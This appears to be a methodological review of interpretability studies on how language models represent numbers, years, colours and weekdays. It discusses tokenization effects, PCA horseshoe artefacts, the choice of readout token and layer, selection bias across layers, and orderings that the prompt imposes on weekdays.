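The year helix that Bhalla and colleagues report could be of this kind. Besides the features that follow the last digit of a year, most of their autoencoders had features that carried information about the decade.

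Llama puts the last digit of a year in its own token, which makes a ten-year cycle very likely. The sentence ends with the year, so the token that Bhalla and colleagues recorded for 1985 is the 5. The vectors for 1975, 1985 and 1995 therefore start out identical at this position, and all information about the decade and century has to come through attention. Any similarity that remains from the identical starting vectors repeats every ten years.

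Gemma shows the same effect more clearly because it has one token per digit. Karkada and colleagues gave it "In the year {year}" and recorded the activations at the last token. Years that share their last one or two digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, had similar activations, which the researchers attribute to tokenization. They also trained word embeddings on Wikipedia, treating each year as a single word rather than a string of digits, and the years formed an open curve in chronological order. This comparison suggests that the similarity between years with the same final digits depends on decimal notation, while the chronological order does not.

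This would be easy to check for Llama by writing the years out in words, or by taking the readout at a later word that is the same in every prompt. Either change should weaken or remove a cycle that comes from the final token, but a cycle that Llama has learned to associate with decades might survive.

### Logarithmic spacing and the length of a number

Small numbers are often represented as further apart than large ones with the same difference, so that 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern using prompts that repeat numbers, like "7=7, 12=12, 95=95, 103=". The model has to complete the prompt with 103, and the researchers recorded its activation at the final equals sign. They used numbers from ranges around powers of ten: 1 to 20, 81 to 120, 981 to 1,020 and so on.

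They placed each number on the first principal component, measured the distance from each cluster to the next, and fitted the i-th distance to α × βⁱ. The spacing is logarithmic if β is 1, because every factor of ten then takes up the same distance, and linear if β is 10.

| Model | Order of the numbers (rank correlation) | β for numbers | Order of random letters by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
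| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.57 |

All six values of β are much closer to 1 than to 10, but the value for Llama 3.1 8B means little because the model's first component barely put the numbers in order. When AlQuabeh and colleagues replaced PCA with a technique that looks for the direction that best predicts the numbers, β ranged from 1.15 to 14.87. This technique pulls the points towards even spacing because its targets are evenly spaced numbers.

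The last column of the table is a control for length. The number of digits in a whole number is its base-10 logarithm, rounded down, plus one, so a model that represented only length would have a coarse logarithmic scale. AlQuabeh and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure using strings of random letters with the same token lengths as the numbers. In Pythia and Mistral, the letter strings lined up by length almost as well as the numbers had. The first component accounted for about twice as much of the variance with numbers as with letters, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, good ordering in those two models is weak evidence of a number line.

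Cacioli separated a number's size from its length more directly. He put 26 values from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences such as "The number {n} is a quantity", averaged each value's activations over the sentences, and used RSA to compare the distances between values with those predicted by logarithmic and even spacing. In Llama 3 8B, where 25 of the 26 values are single tokens, the distances in the best layers had a rank correlation of 0.93–0.96 with logarithmic spacing and 0.51–0.69 with even spacing. Logarithmic spacing fit better in all 16 layers of the second half of the network, with both Euclidean and cosine distance, and the result was the same in Mistral. The logarithm of the value explained 55–63% of the variance in the distances on its own, and the number of digits explained 8–15%.

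This is good evidence for logarithmic spacing across a wide range, but much weaker evidence about the digit circles. Cacioli planned to look for repeating patterns only if the smooth curves fit badly, and they fit well, so he never ran that analysis. His values would also have made a cycle of ten hard to see, because every value above 10 ends in 0 or 5. A researcher who samples 10, 20, 30 and so on will find a smooth scale, even in a model where sampling every whole number may reveal a helix.

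The width of the range also affects the measured spacing. AlQuabeh and colleagues point out that a logarithm looks straight over a short interval. It departs from a straight line by less than 4% of its total rise between 60 and 80, but by 58% between 1 and 1,000. A study of adult body weights could therefore report even spacing and a study of prices could report logarithmic spacing, even if the model represents numbers the same way in both.

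### The range of values and the arch

The sampled range also determines the shape of a PCA plot, even when the model treats every part of the range alike. Suppose that a researcher samples evenly spaced values from 0 to L, and that the similarity between two activations depends only on how far apart the values are, falling steadily with distance. Since neighbours are similar, the patterns that account for the most variance change slowly from one value to the next. The slowest possible pattern runs from high at one end of the range to low at the other, and the next slowest goes down and comes back up. When similarity reaches across most of the range, the first two components are approximately

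cos(πx/L) and cos(2πx/L).

These are uncorrelated, as principal components must be, but one determines the other. Write θ for πx/L. Then cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, so the second component is twice the square of the first, minus one. That is a parabola:

| Position in the range | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 1 |
| a quarter of the way | 0.71 | 0 |
| middle | 0 | −1 |
| three quarters of the way | −0.71 | 0 |
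| end | −1 | 1 |

A plain ordered list of values thus appears as an arch. Statisticians call this the horseshoe effect, the subject of *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* by Holmes, Diaconis and Goel (2008). Multidimensional scaling is related to PCA but starts from a table of distances.

The arch always turns in the middle of the sample. It turns at 50 when the ages run from 1 to 99 and at 25 when they stop at 49, so the turn at 50 does not show that the model has a concept of middle age. The researcher's choice of ages, not the model, determines L in the formula.

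Karkada and colleagues explain why similarity would fall smoothly in the first place. Their theory is about word embeddings, which earlier systems such as word2vec learn from how often words appear near each other. For two words i and j, the relevant quantity is approximately

log(P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))),

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words close together and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. It is positive when the words appear together more often than chance would predict. If one arranges these quantities in a table with a row and a column for every word, the embeddings are, to a good approximation, the table's leading eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. Eigenvectors are the patterns that PCA extracts from a table of similarities.

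The next step is to assume that, for words on a common scale, the entry in the table depends only on the distance between them. May would then appear with July as often as October appears with December, after adjusting for how common each month is. Karkada and colleagues found that this assumption describes months and years in Wikipedia well, and that the entries fall roughly exponentially with distance.

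The shapes follow from the mathematics. On a cycle, the eigenvectors are waves that come in pairs, a sine and a cosine with the same frequency and strength, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. On a range with two ends, the waves don't pair up. If one rescales the range to run from −1 to 1 and co-occurrence falls as exp(−distance/σ), each component is a wave with some frequency k and an amplitude of

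√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²)).

Faster waves have smaller amplitudes, so the slow ones make up the first two components and the fast ones appear in later components. When σ is much larger than the range, the first two waves are the cosines in the table above. The first three components then account for 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, which is a useful baseline for a scale with no special structure. When similarity fades sooner, the frequencies increase. When σ is half the range, the first wave peaks before it reaches the ends, so the tips of the arch curl inwards to form a horseshoe.

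Karkada and colleagues found the predicted curves in their Wikipedia embeddings, for the months and for the years 1700 to 2020, and similar ones in Gemma 2 2B. The agreement in Gemma still lacks a proof, because they prove the results only for word embeddings, and a language model can do things that word embeddings cannot, such as working out from context whether "may" is a month.

When Karkada and colleagues deleted all the information about how often months occur with other months, the months' representations still formed a circle. The months get their order from how often they occur with thousands of seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", so the geometry of a scale doesn't depend on a few sentences that list its values in order.

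The curve is thus a real property of the vectors. The distances exist in the full space, not just in the PCA projection, and later layers could use them. Karkada and colleagues also prove that a linear probe can recover a position from the first few waves, with an error that shrinks as it uses more of them. But ages, years, temperatures and house numbers would all produce much the same curve as long as neighbouring values occur in similar contexts. An arch is evidence of an order with two ends, and a circle is evidence of a cycle, but neither is evidence that the model encodes anything about ageing or heat.

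Departures from the expected curve give more specific evidence than its overall shape. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that their relation to neighbouring years is unusual. A similar kink at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, where water freezes, would reveal more about a model's concept of temperature than the whole arch.

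The same mathematics could also explain the helix of years. With the cosines above, the third component is cos(3πx/L). As the first component runs from one end to the other, the second and third wind around it about one and a quarter times. This looks like a short helix, although the calculation doesn't involve decimal digits. The two explanations predict different numbers of turns. If the 199 prompts of Bhalla and colleagues cover consecutive years, a ten-year cycle would produce about twenty turns, or about ten if half as many years were sampled. Smooth similarity would produce one or two turns in both cases.

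## Which token and which layer are read

Studies that use prompt templates often keep only one of the many activations that a prompt produces. The choice of token determines which words can have influenced that activation, and the choice of layer determines how far the model has got in processing them. Trying other tokens and layers takes almost no extra computation, because the same run produces all the activations.

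### What an activation can depend on

Llama is a causal model, as are GPT-2, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. In these models, attention copies information to a token only from that token and earlier ones. Write hᵢ(l) for the activation at token i after layer l. The next layer computes

hᵢ(l + 1) = hᵢ(l) + F(h₁(l), …, hᵢ(l)),

where F is everything the layer adds. No token after i appears on the right-hand side. The same is true of every earlier layer, so the activation at token i depends only on the text up to and including token i, however deep the layer.

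"Today it's 72 degrees Fahrenheit outside" describes a pleasant day, while "Today it's 72 degrees Celsius outside" describes lethal heat. The activation at "72" is still identical in all 32 layers, because the sentences don't differ until the unit, which can affect only its own activation and those of later tokens. Finding the same geometry for both scales at the number token would therefore not show that the model ignores units, because no other result was possible.

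When the model reaches "72", it has processed only "Today it's 72", which could continue with "days until the election". "They are 42" could similarly continue with "miles away". The concept is available at the number only if the sentence introduces it earlier, as in "In degrees Celsius, today's temperature is 72". In the weekday sentences, the time comes before the day, which is why Gupta and colleagues could find the hour in the activation at the day.

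*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) contrasts Llama 3.1 8B, which uses only the text up to and including a token, with masked and diffusion models, which use the text on both sides. Abdou and colleagues used BERT, a masked model, to study colour terms. In their frame "the {colour} {object} is there", the object could therefore affect BERT's activation at the colour word, whereas in Llama it could not.

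### What the recorded token can hold

Bhalla and colleagues recorded the last token of each of their six sentences, but "last token" means different things in different sentences.

| Concept | Token recorded | Same token in every prompt? | Likely continuation | Shape reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | "color" | yes | a colour name | bowl |
| Place | "of" | yes | the name of a country | tree |
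| Temperature | "outside" | yes | more of the sentence, or its end | line |
| Age | full stop | yes | a new sentence | line |
| Year | last piece of the year | no | more of the date, or a full stop | helix |
| Day of the week | the day's name | no | more of the sentence, or its end | circle |

When the recorded token is part of the value, its vector encodes some of the value's spelling even in the earliest layers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) warns that patterns in early layers can reflect the current token.

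A fixed token after the value, like the full stop in the age sentence, holds only the information about the value that attention has brought to it, and the amount varies between sentences. Gupta and colleagues took 16-token excerpts of web text that contained a weekday and tried to identify the day from the activations at the tokens after it. Accuracy was close to chance in most layers, and in layer 28 the ring of days had only about a tenth of the radius it had at the weekday itself. But in their sentences about uncertain flight days, the activations at the full stop were enough to identify which day the sentence favoured.

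The activation at "color" in the hex sentence may also reflect the model's prediction of the next word, a colour name. Two hex codes may therefore lie close together on the bowl partly because both make "blue" the likely next word. In their steering test, Bhalla and colleagues added an ending to the temperature sentence to prompt words such as "cold" and "warm", but added nothing to the hex sentence.

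Gupta and colleagues measured how much next-token probability a model gives to possible answers at the position being read. After the prompt "What day is two days after Monday?" and a cue for the answer, the model gave the seven day names a combined 74%. At the full stop of sentences like "On Monday, she missed her train.", it gave them 2%.

The same question also shows that the layers from which the day can be read depend on the token. At the word "Monday", the day was perfectly recoverable from layer 2 onwards. At the last token of the answer cue, accuracy in layer 2 was 12%, slightly below the chance level of one in seven. The day was still hardly recoverable there at layer 8, and accuracy didn't pass 80% until layer 18. Steering at "Monday" produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but never by layer 22, presumably because later tokens had already received the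 information.

*The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) tracks how concepts form across layers and records the final token by default. It acknowledges this as a limitation, citing a finding by Zhao and colleagues that a model encodes the harmfulness of a request at the end of the instruction but its own refusal at a later token. A layer profile from one position may not hold for a concept that the model encodes at another.

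In every case in the table above, the shape corresponds to the position of the token read. The bowl and the tree come from tokens where an answer should follow, both lines come from fixed tokens where no answer is expected, and the helix and circle come from the values themselves. The concepts may instead explain the shapes, since colours and places vary in more than one way and weekdays repeat, but these cases are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

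### One token or an average

Loyola and colleagues mostly avoided choosing a token by averaging over each colour description. They also compared the two readouts on up to 1,000 English descriptions. These are the scores for the match with CIELAB in each model's best layer:

| Model | Average over tokens | Last token only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.22 | 0.08 |
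| Gemma 2 2B | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.22 | 0.04 |

The five models score nearly the same when their representations are averaged across tokens, but Llama scores six times as high as Mistral when only the last token is read. A researcher who used only the last token might conclude that Mistral has hardly any colour structure. Loyola and colleagues suspect that token position and prompt format distort the representations at the end of the text, and they recommend averaging.

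Averaging over all the tokens in a prompt works less well when the template is long. In a causal model, every token before the blank has the same activation in every prompt, so these tokens add only a constant to the average. The more words come before the blank, the more alike the values look under cosine distance. Averaging over only the value's own tokens avoids this, but leaves out anything the model computes later in the sentence.

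### Colour, pitch, taste and emotion at the end of a prompt

In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) used last-token activations to compare Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 7B and Qwen3 4B with human perception.

| Domain | Template | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | The description of the color given as #{code} | similarity judgements and confusions |
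| Pitch | The description of sound of musical tone {value} Hz | similarity judgements and confusions |
| Taste | The description of taste on tongue given by {taste} | similarity judgements and confusions |
| Emotion | Describe the person who is feeling {emotion} | ratings of words |

A confusion here means that people mistook one stimulus for another, a sign that the two are similar. The data for colour, pitch and taste came from a 2023 compilation of psychological studies. The emotion ratings measured how pleasant, arousing and dominant each feeling is, and Singh and Chopra converted them into cosine distances.

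For every layer, they computed the cosine distance between each pair of activations and used multidimensional scaling to draw a flat map that preserved those distances as well as possible. They then scored the layer in two ways. One was RSA, with the human distances as the hypothesis. The other, Procrustes analysis, rotates or reflects the model's map until it fits the human map as closely as possible:

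score = 1 − ½ min ‖YR − Z‖²,

where Y holds the model's map coordinates, Z holds the human ones and R is the rotation or reflection. The score is 1 for a perfect fit.

A Procrustes score needs a baseline, because some rotation will always partly align two maps. If both maps have the same overall size, as the formula implies, two unrelated maps of ten random points score about 0.4 on average. With 100 points, the average is about 0.1. This chance alignment may partly explain why taste had high Procrustes scores but low RSA scores. The map also discards whatever doesn't fit into two dimensions, while RSA uses the full distances.

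In Llama 3 8B, the colours formed a ring like the human colour wheel. The match was weak at first, peaked in the early-to-middle layers and then declined. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 7B showed the same pattern. In Qwen3 4B, the match also recovered briefly in deeper layers before falling again. Tones formed an arc in the middle layers, as any ordered scale tends to, but the arc later became distorted. The taste map was noisy, appearing early and fading quickly. Emotion peaked latest and stayed comparatively stable, so the word "transiently" in the title describes it less well than the other domains.

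Reading the vector at the last token guarantees part of the initial rise. The pitch sentence always ends in "Hz", so before the first layer the vector is identical for every tone and can't reflect differences between them. The colour sentence ends in the last token of a hex code. Under the Llama 3 tokeniser's rules, three of the paper's sample codes, 9B081A, 73B7C3 and AAC901, end in the tokens "A", "3" and "901". In the first two, that token is the final digit of the blue value, which can change the value by at most 15 on a scale of 0 to 255. Information about the rest of the colour has to reach the last token through attention.

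Loyola and colleagues found no such rise in Llama 3.1 8B when they averaged over colour descriptions. The match was best before the first layer, where words like "red" already carry their associations. When they used only the last token, the match was best in layer 3. The late decline appears in both studies, so it is better established than the rise. Both papers attribute the decline to late layers specialising in producing the next token, which doesn't require preserving perceptual similarity.

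Singh and Chopra say they kept their prompts minimal to avoid adding semantic bias, so that the activations would mainly reflect the model's "intrinsic encoding" of each stimulus. A short prompt contains fewer distractions but still sets a task. "Describe the person who is feeling afraid" led the models to write about tense muscles and shallow breathing, and the geometry of the activations at "afraid" may partly reflect preparation for such an answer. Singh and Chopra tested no alternative wordings, and in their limitations they call for evaluation under other prompting conditions.

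The paper words the colour prompt in three ways, so it isn't clear that the prompt was constant. The main text has "The description of color given as", the list of prompts has "The description of the color given as", and the sample completions follow "Description of color given by". These differences may well be harmless, but the paper reports no comparison of the three wordings.

### A ring and a bowl from hex codes

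Bhalla and colleagues also used hex codes, and their model, Llama 3.1 8B, is a close relative of Llama 3 8B, but they found that the color representations formed a bowl rather than a ring. They recorded activations at the word "color" after the code, while Singh and Chopra recorded them at the end of the code. They used layer 19, while Singh and Chopra showed results from the layer that best matched human judgements. The prompts also differed in wording, as one led up to a name and the other to a description.

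The choice of colours alone could explain the difference, as it could explain the loop of colour names. The human map that Singh and Chopra used is a colour wheel, which suggests that their colours differed mainly in hue and lacked the variation in lightness that a bowl requires.

An experiment could largely settle this by running both sentences on the same codes and recording every layer at the end of the code and at the last word of the sentence. If the ring appeared at the end of the code and the bowl at "color", the difference would be due to the position. If both sentences gave a bowl at the end of the code, the ring probably came from the selection of colours.

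### Choosing the layer

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* divides a model's layers into an initial transition, a long intermediate stage with fairly stable geometry and a final stage specialised for output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the intermediate stage runs from about layer 4 to the final layers, so layer 19 is well inside it. The stage contains more than twenty layers, and the best one to read depends on the concept. When Loyola and colleagues trained linear probes for six colour tasks, such as telling warm colours from cool ones, accuracy peaked between layers 2 and 10.

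Many researchers therefore score every layer and report the best, but a maximum is biased upwards. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that even when two sets of representations are unrelated, the expected best score can be as high as

μ + Cσ√(log M),

where μ is the average score by chance, σ measures its spread, M is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. Suppose that a model has 33 scores, one for the input and one for each of 32 layers, and that they vary by chance around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. If they were independent, the highest would average about 0.21. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller. If the 33 scores amounted to only five independent tries, the average would be 0.12.

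A rise and fall across layers can also occur by chance. If the scores at 33 layers were independent noise, the highest would be at a layer other than the first or last 94% of the time. Singh and Chopra's colour profile is more convincing because three of their four models show the same pattern. However, their main figure shows each domain at its best layer in whichever model was clearest, chosen from well over a hundred layers. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling the stimuli at each layer separately, which doesn't correct for choosing the highest-scoring layer.

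The same problem affects other choices made after seeing the results. Loyola and colleagues highlight a correlation of 0.70 across Llama's layers between the match with CIELAB and accuracy on warm and cool colours. It was one of 120 correlations, 12.5% of which were statistically significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The average strength was 0.38.

Gröger and colleagues correct for the selection by repeating it on shuffled data. For a study of colour, the procedure would be:

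1. Shuffle the colour labels, using the same shuffle for every layer.
2. Score every layer and keep the highest score.
3. Repeat this K times.
4. Calculate p = (1 + the number of shuffled maxima at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1).

Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, so the correction isn't larger than it needs to be. Correcting each layer separately and then taking the maximum doesn't work. In simulations, the result still rose with the number of layers. The test also assumes the labels are interchangeable, so if 20 prompts share each colour, one has to shuffle whole groups of prompts.

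Correcting for the number of layers and the width of the models can change a conclusion. Earlier work had reported that vision and language models become more alike as they improve. In 204 pairs of models, Gröger and colleagues found that this correction lowered the correlation between language ability and one common similarity score from 0.86 to 0.45. Scores based on which items are nearest neighbours hardly changed.

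Another solution is to choose the layer on some of the data and report the score on the rest. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) uses separate stimuli for the two steps. Splitting a small set of stimuli leaves few pairs for each step, because 20 colours give 190 pairs but 10 give only 45. *Better audio representations are more brain-like* (2025) rotates the held-out part so that every stimulus contributes to the final score. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) holds out people rather than stimuli, which guards against choosing a layer that suits only particular people, but the layer may still suit only particular stimuli.

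In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) record three sites in each prompt. They fit a shape on half the data, score it on the other half, and display the best-scoring layer. If the held-out half also decides which layer is best, that layer's score is still somewhat optimistic, because a split prevents this bias only in steps that don't use the held-out data.

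Fixing the layer in advance removes the inflation, because there is only one score. It also means that all concepts are read at the same depth, as in the six plots from layer 19. But a weak score could then mean either that the concept is absent or that it is strongest at another layer. Singh and Chopra found that taste peaked first, followed by pitch, colour and emotion, so any single layer would have favoured one domain over the others. Reporting the scores for all layers alongside the fixed-layer score would distinguish the two cases.

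A fixed layer number makes little sense for comparing models, so Gupta and colleagues recorded activations at a fixed fraction of the depth. They used 87.5%, which is layer 28 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 42 in GPT-2 XL. But equal fractions don't always correspond to the same stage of processing. The intermediate stage starts at about layer 4 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and about layer 34 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. A reading a quarter of the way through would fall inside that stage in the 8B model but well before it in the 70B model.

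## How the surrounding words change the shape

Tiblias and colleagues found different shapes for the same dates depending on how the prompt ended. Each prompt had three sentences such as "Rose painted a mural on the 16th of June", each with a different name and date, followed by an unfinished sentence to be completed with one of the names. The activations at the last token fitted a circle of dates when the unfinished sentence was "The first person that painted a mural was". They fell into four clusters, one for each season, when it was "The only person that painted a mural in spring is". A third ending, about a cold or a warm month, gave two clusters.

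Tiblias and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the date, the last token of the prompt, and the name the model generated. The question follows the dates, so in these causal models it could affect only the two later positions. The fit was closest at the date and looser at the later positions.

### Fitting a shape instead of naming it

Most of the shapes described so far were named from plots. Tiblias and colleagues start from a list of candidate shapes and measure how well the activations fit each one. They call the method supervised multidimensional scaling, and it has five steps:

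1. Give each prompt a label y. In the "first person" prompts, this is the correct person's date, scaled so that 1 January is 0 and 31 December is 1.
2. Choose a formula d for the distance that a candidate shape would put between two labels.
3. Use multidimensional scaling to turn those distances into ideal coordinates, with three numbers per prompt.
4. Fit a linear map W from the activations to the ideal coordinates, using part of the data.
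5. Apply W to the rest of the data and measure how far the distances are from the ideal ones.

In principle, W should minimise

L = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²,

where xᵢ is the activation for prompt i and the sum runs over all pairs of prompts. Minimising this directly is slow, so the fourth step uses ordinary regression as a shortcut. The final step computes the stress on the held-out prompts:

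S = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − d(yᵢ, yⱼ))² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)².

A perfect fit has a stress of 0. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better.

The table gives the seven candidate shapes and their scores for the chat-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B. Δ is the absolute difference between two labels, Λ is the absolute difference between their logarithms, and M is the highest label.

| Shape | Distance | Who was first? | Which season? | Cold or warm? |
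|---|---|---|---|---|
| line | Δ | 1.85 | 6.31 | 6.31 |
| logarithmic line | Λ | 1.23 | 6.23 | 6.31 |
| semicircle | 2 sin(πΔ/2) | 2.15 | 6.55 | 6.31 |
| logarithmic semicircle | 2 sin(πΛ/2) | 1.96 | 6.43 | 6.31 |
| circle | 2 sin(π min(Δ, 1 − Δ)) | 2.27 | 6.52 | 0.00 |
| discrete circle | min(Δ, M + 1 − Δ) | 2.21 | 2.92 | 6.31 |
| clusters | 0 if the labels match, otherwise 1 | 0.46 | 6.85 | 6.31 |

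1 January and 31 December are at distance 0 on the circle but as far apart as two dates can be on the line. The circle was also the best shape for dates in Qwen2.5 3B, Gemma 2 2B, and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

### What the date result establishes

The scores in the first column are close. If the logarithm is natural, the stress is 0.10 for the circle and 0.12 for the semicircle. In most tasks, cross-validation could not separate the best shape from the second to fourth best. Tiblias and colleagues then resampled the data 500 times and found a significant winner for every question except the one about temperature. Extra resamples can make a small, consistent difference significant without making it larger.

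In the season column, all but one of the shapes fit almost perfectly. A linear map can normally move four tight clusters in a high-dimensional space to any four target points, whether these lie on a line, on a circle or at equal distances. The high scores therefore show that some projection groups the prompts by season, but they are little evidence of how the seasons are arranged. Tiblias and colleagues point out that with two clusters the shapes can't be told apart at all. The circle scores 0 in that case because its formula treats the labels 0 and 1 as the same point.

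A more serious problem is that the season question names the season. The correct person is always the one whose date falls in that season, so the label matches a word that appears just before the last token. The clusters may therefore reflect the wording of the question rather than the dates. This is more likely because the prompts count 16 June as spring and 8 December as autumn. A model that sorted dates by month would probably misplace some of these borderline cases, yet the fit is nearly perfect. The temperature question has the same problem.

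Tiblias and colleagues also scored the first question only with days of the year and the second only with seasons. The circle of dates may therefore still be present in the season prompts, and season clusters may be present in the date prompts. An ending such as "The season in which Rose painted her mural was" would avoid naming the season, and one could then score both sets of labels under both endings. Without that test, the result shows that the ending affects what is easy to read at the last token, but not that the dates themselves moved from a circle into clusters.

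A control with shuffled labels tests whether the method could force any data into any shape. In Llama 3.2 3B, shuffling lowered the score for the circle of dates by 0.93 and the score for season clusters by 4.51, both to about 1.0. The method therefore needs a real relation between labels and activations. But shuffling breaks the link to both the season word and the dates, so the control doesn't show which of them produced the clusters.

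The logarithmic line fit best for durations, such as a workshop "lasting 1 day", and for frequencies, such as watering the plants every day. This resembles the logarithmic spacing of plain numbers, but Tiblias and colleagues caution that their labels were also logarithmically spaced, from days to weeks, months and years. That choice of labels could have produced the logarithmic fit.

The surrounding words can also hide a shape. One set of prompts gave clock times for three people's naps and ended "It is now 19:37. The last person who napped is". The times formed a circle at their own tokens, but no clear shape appeared at the end of the prompt. Tiblias and colleagues suspect that the second clock time, in the same format, interfered with the first.

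### Weekdays in a new order

A prompt can also contradict the usual meaning of a value. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the calendar had been redefined, listed the seven days in a scrambled order and stated that the normal order did not apply. They then asked questions such as "What is 2 steps after Monday?"

They used six wordings and one to six steps, which gave 36 questions per day, and averaged the activations into one centroid for each day. The readout was at the last token before the answer, three quarters of the way through the layers. After subtracting the mean of the centroids, they used RSA to compare the cosine distances with the distances round a ring,

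min(|i − j|, 7 − |i − j|),

where i and j are the positions of two days. Using the positions in the scrambled list tests for the imposed order, and using the positions in an ordinary week tests for the usual one. These are the averages over ten scrambles:

| Model | Imposed order | Usual order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 31B | +0.87 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 12B | +0.81 | −0.03 |
| Gemma E4B | +0.72 | +0.06 |
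| Gemma E2B | +0.60 | −0.06 |
| Qwen 27B | +0.67 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 9B | +0.10 | +0.44 |
| Qwen 4B | +0.31 | +0.24 |

In Gemma 31B, the distances no longer reflected the usual order. Months and clock hours gave similar results. Llama 3.1 8B, the model used for the six template shapes, scored only 0.08 for the imposed order of days. David and Fomin conclude that larger models follow the rule more cleanly, but size can't fully explain the results, because the smallest Gemma model followed the imposed order of days, while Qwen 9B did worse than Qwen 4B. For months, however, Qwen 9B followed the rule, scoring +0.60 for the imposed order and +0.19 for the usual one.

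The questions might have produced the imposed ring, because the model was about to name a day in that order. David and Fomin also tried prompts that only mentioned a day or placed it in a short story. The imposed order still scored higher in Gemma 31B, by 0.52 for a mention and 0.46 for a story, compared with 0.90 for the direct questions. So asking about the order strengthens the ring but isn't necessary for it.

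The measured geometry depended on the readout position as well as the rule. At the token for the day in the question, Gemma 31B still represented the weekdays in their usual order, even though it had already read the new order. The new order appeared between that token and the end of the sentence. A researcher who recorded only at the day token would have concluded that the rule had no effect on the geometry.

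### A tree of weekdays

David and Fomin also told the models that the days formed a family tree, with one day at the top, two below it and four at the bottom. In Gemma 31B, the distances between days then had a correlation of 0.67 with differences in depth, and the ring was gone. The effective dimension also fell from about 4 under an imposed cycle to about 2. This is

(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where the λ are the variances along the principal components. It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one component and 2 if it is split equally between two. Qwen 27B gave nearly the same results.

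Reordering a ring cannot produce three levels, so the change is more than a relabelling. But calling the result a tree overstates it. In larger trees made from everyday nouns, parents and children were the pairs farthest apart, although a tree links them directly. David and Fomin say they do not claim a faithful tree. The levels may also reflect how the prompt mentions each day. The top day appears only as a parent, the middle days as both parent and child, and the bottom days only as children. A model that represented only these roles, and not depth, would produce the same three levels.

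### Swapping one day for another

To test whether the model uses this information, David and Fomin applied activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with one from another. Suppose the question names Monday and they replace Monday's activation with Friday's. If the model relies on that activation, it should answer with the day after Friday.

Gemma 31B gave the expected answer for all 42 pairs of days in both scrambles, at the layers where patching works. For Friday, it answered with the next day in the new list under the scrambled calendar and with Saturday under the normal calendar. A random vector of the same length produced the expected answer 14% of the time, which is chance. In the smaller models, patching worked only in early layers, or for only one of the two calendars.

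The activation at the day therefore identifies the day, and the context supplies the order. A model could pass this test by finding Friday in the prompt's list and copying the next item, so the experiment doesn't show that the model moves around a ring. Gemma 31B's answers are consistent with copying, because without written reasoning it got every one-step question right but only 57% of all questions from one to six steps. David and Fomin acknowledge that patching does not identify the geometric direction that carries the information.

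### Weekdays that kept their order

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, found the usual weekday order much harder to displace. They arranged the seven days in a new ring that linked days that are not neighbours in the week. Their prompts listed many pairs of linked days without stating a rule. They averaged the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at each day's own tokens and ran PCA. In layer 21, the first two components showed the usual week, and the third and fourth showed the new ring. Given enough pairs, the model still learned to predict linked days well.

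Words with no order of their own gave way more easily. When Park and colleagues placed words such as "apple" and "orange" on a ring, the first two components came to show that ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but on opposite sides by layer 26. To track the change, they measured

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 for linked words and 0 for the rest. This quantity, known as the Dirichlet energy, is small when linked words lie close together. It fell as the prompt grew longer and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb.

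The new weekday ring may not depend on the prompt. Park and colleagues describe the new links, drawn across the usual ring, as a star. The theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts that the third and fourth components of a cycle are waves that repeat twice a week, which places days three apart, such as Monday and Thursday, next to each other. If the star joins days three apart, a ring in that order would appear in these components even without the prompt. Running the same PCA on ordinary sentences about weekdays would show whether it does.

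The two weekday experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | David and Fomin | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the prompt gives the order | a stated rule that cancels the usual order | many example pairs |
| Token | last token before the answer | the days themselves |
| Model | eight models, with the clearest results in Gemma 31B and Qwen 27B | mainly Llama 3.1 8B |
| Measure | RSA over all dimensions | rank of the principal components |
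| Order that dominates | imposed, in the larger models | usual |

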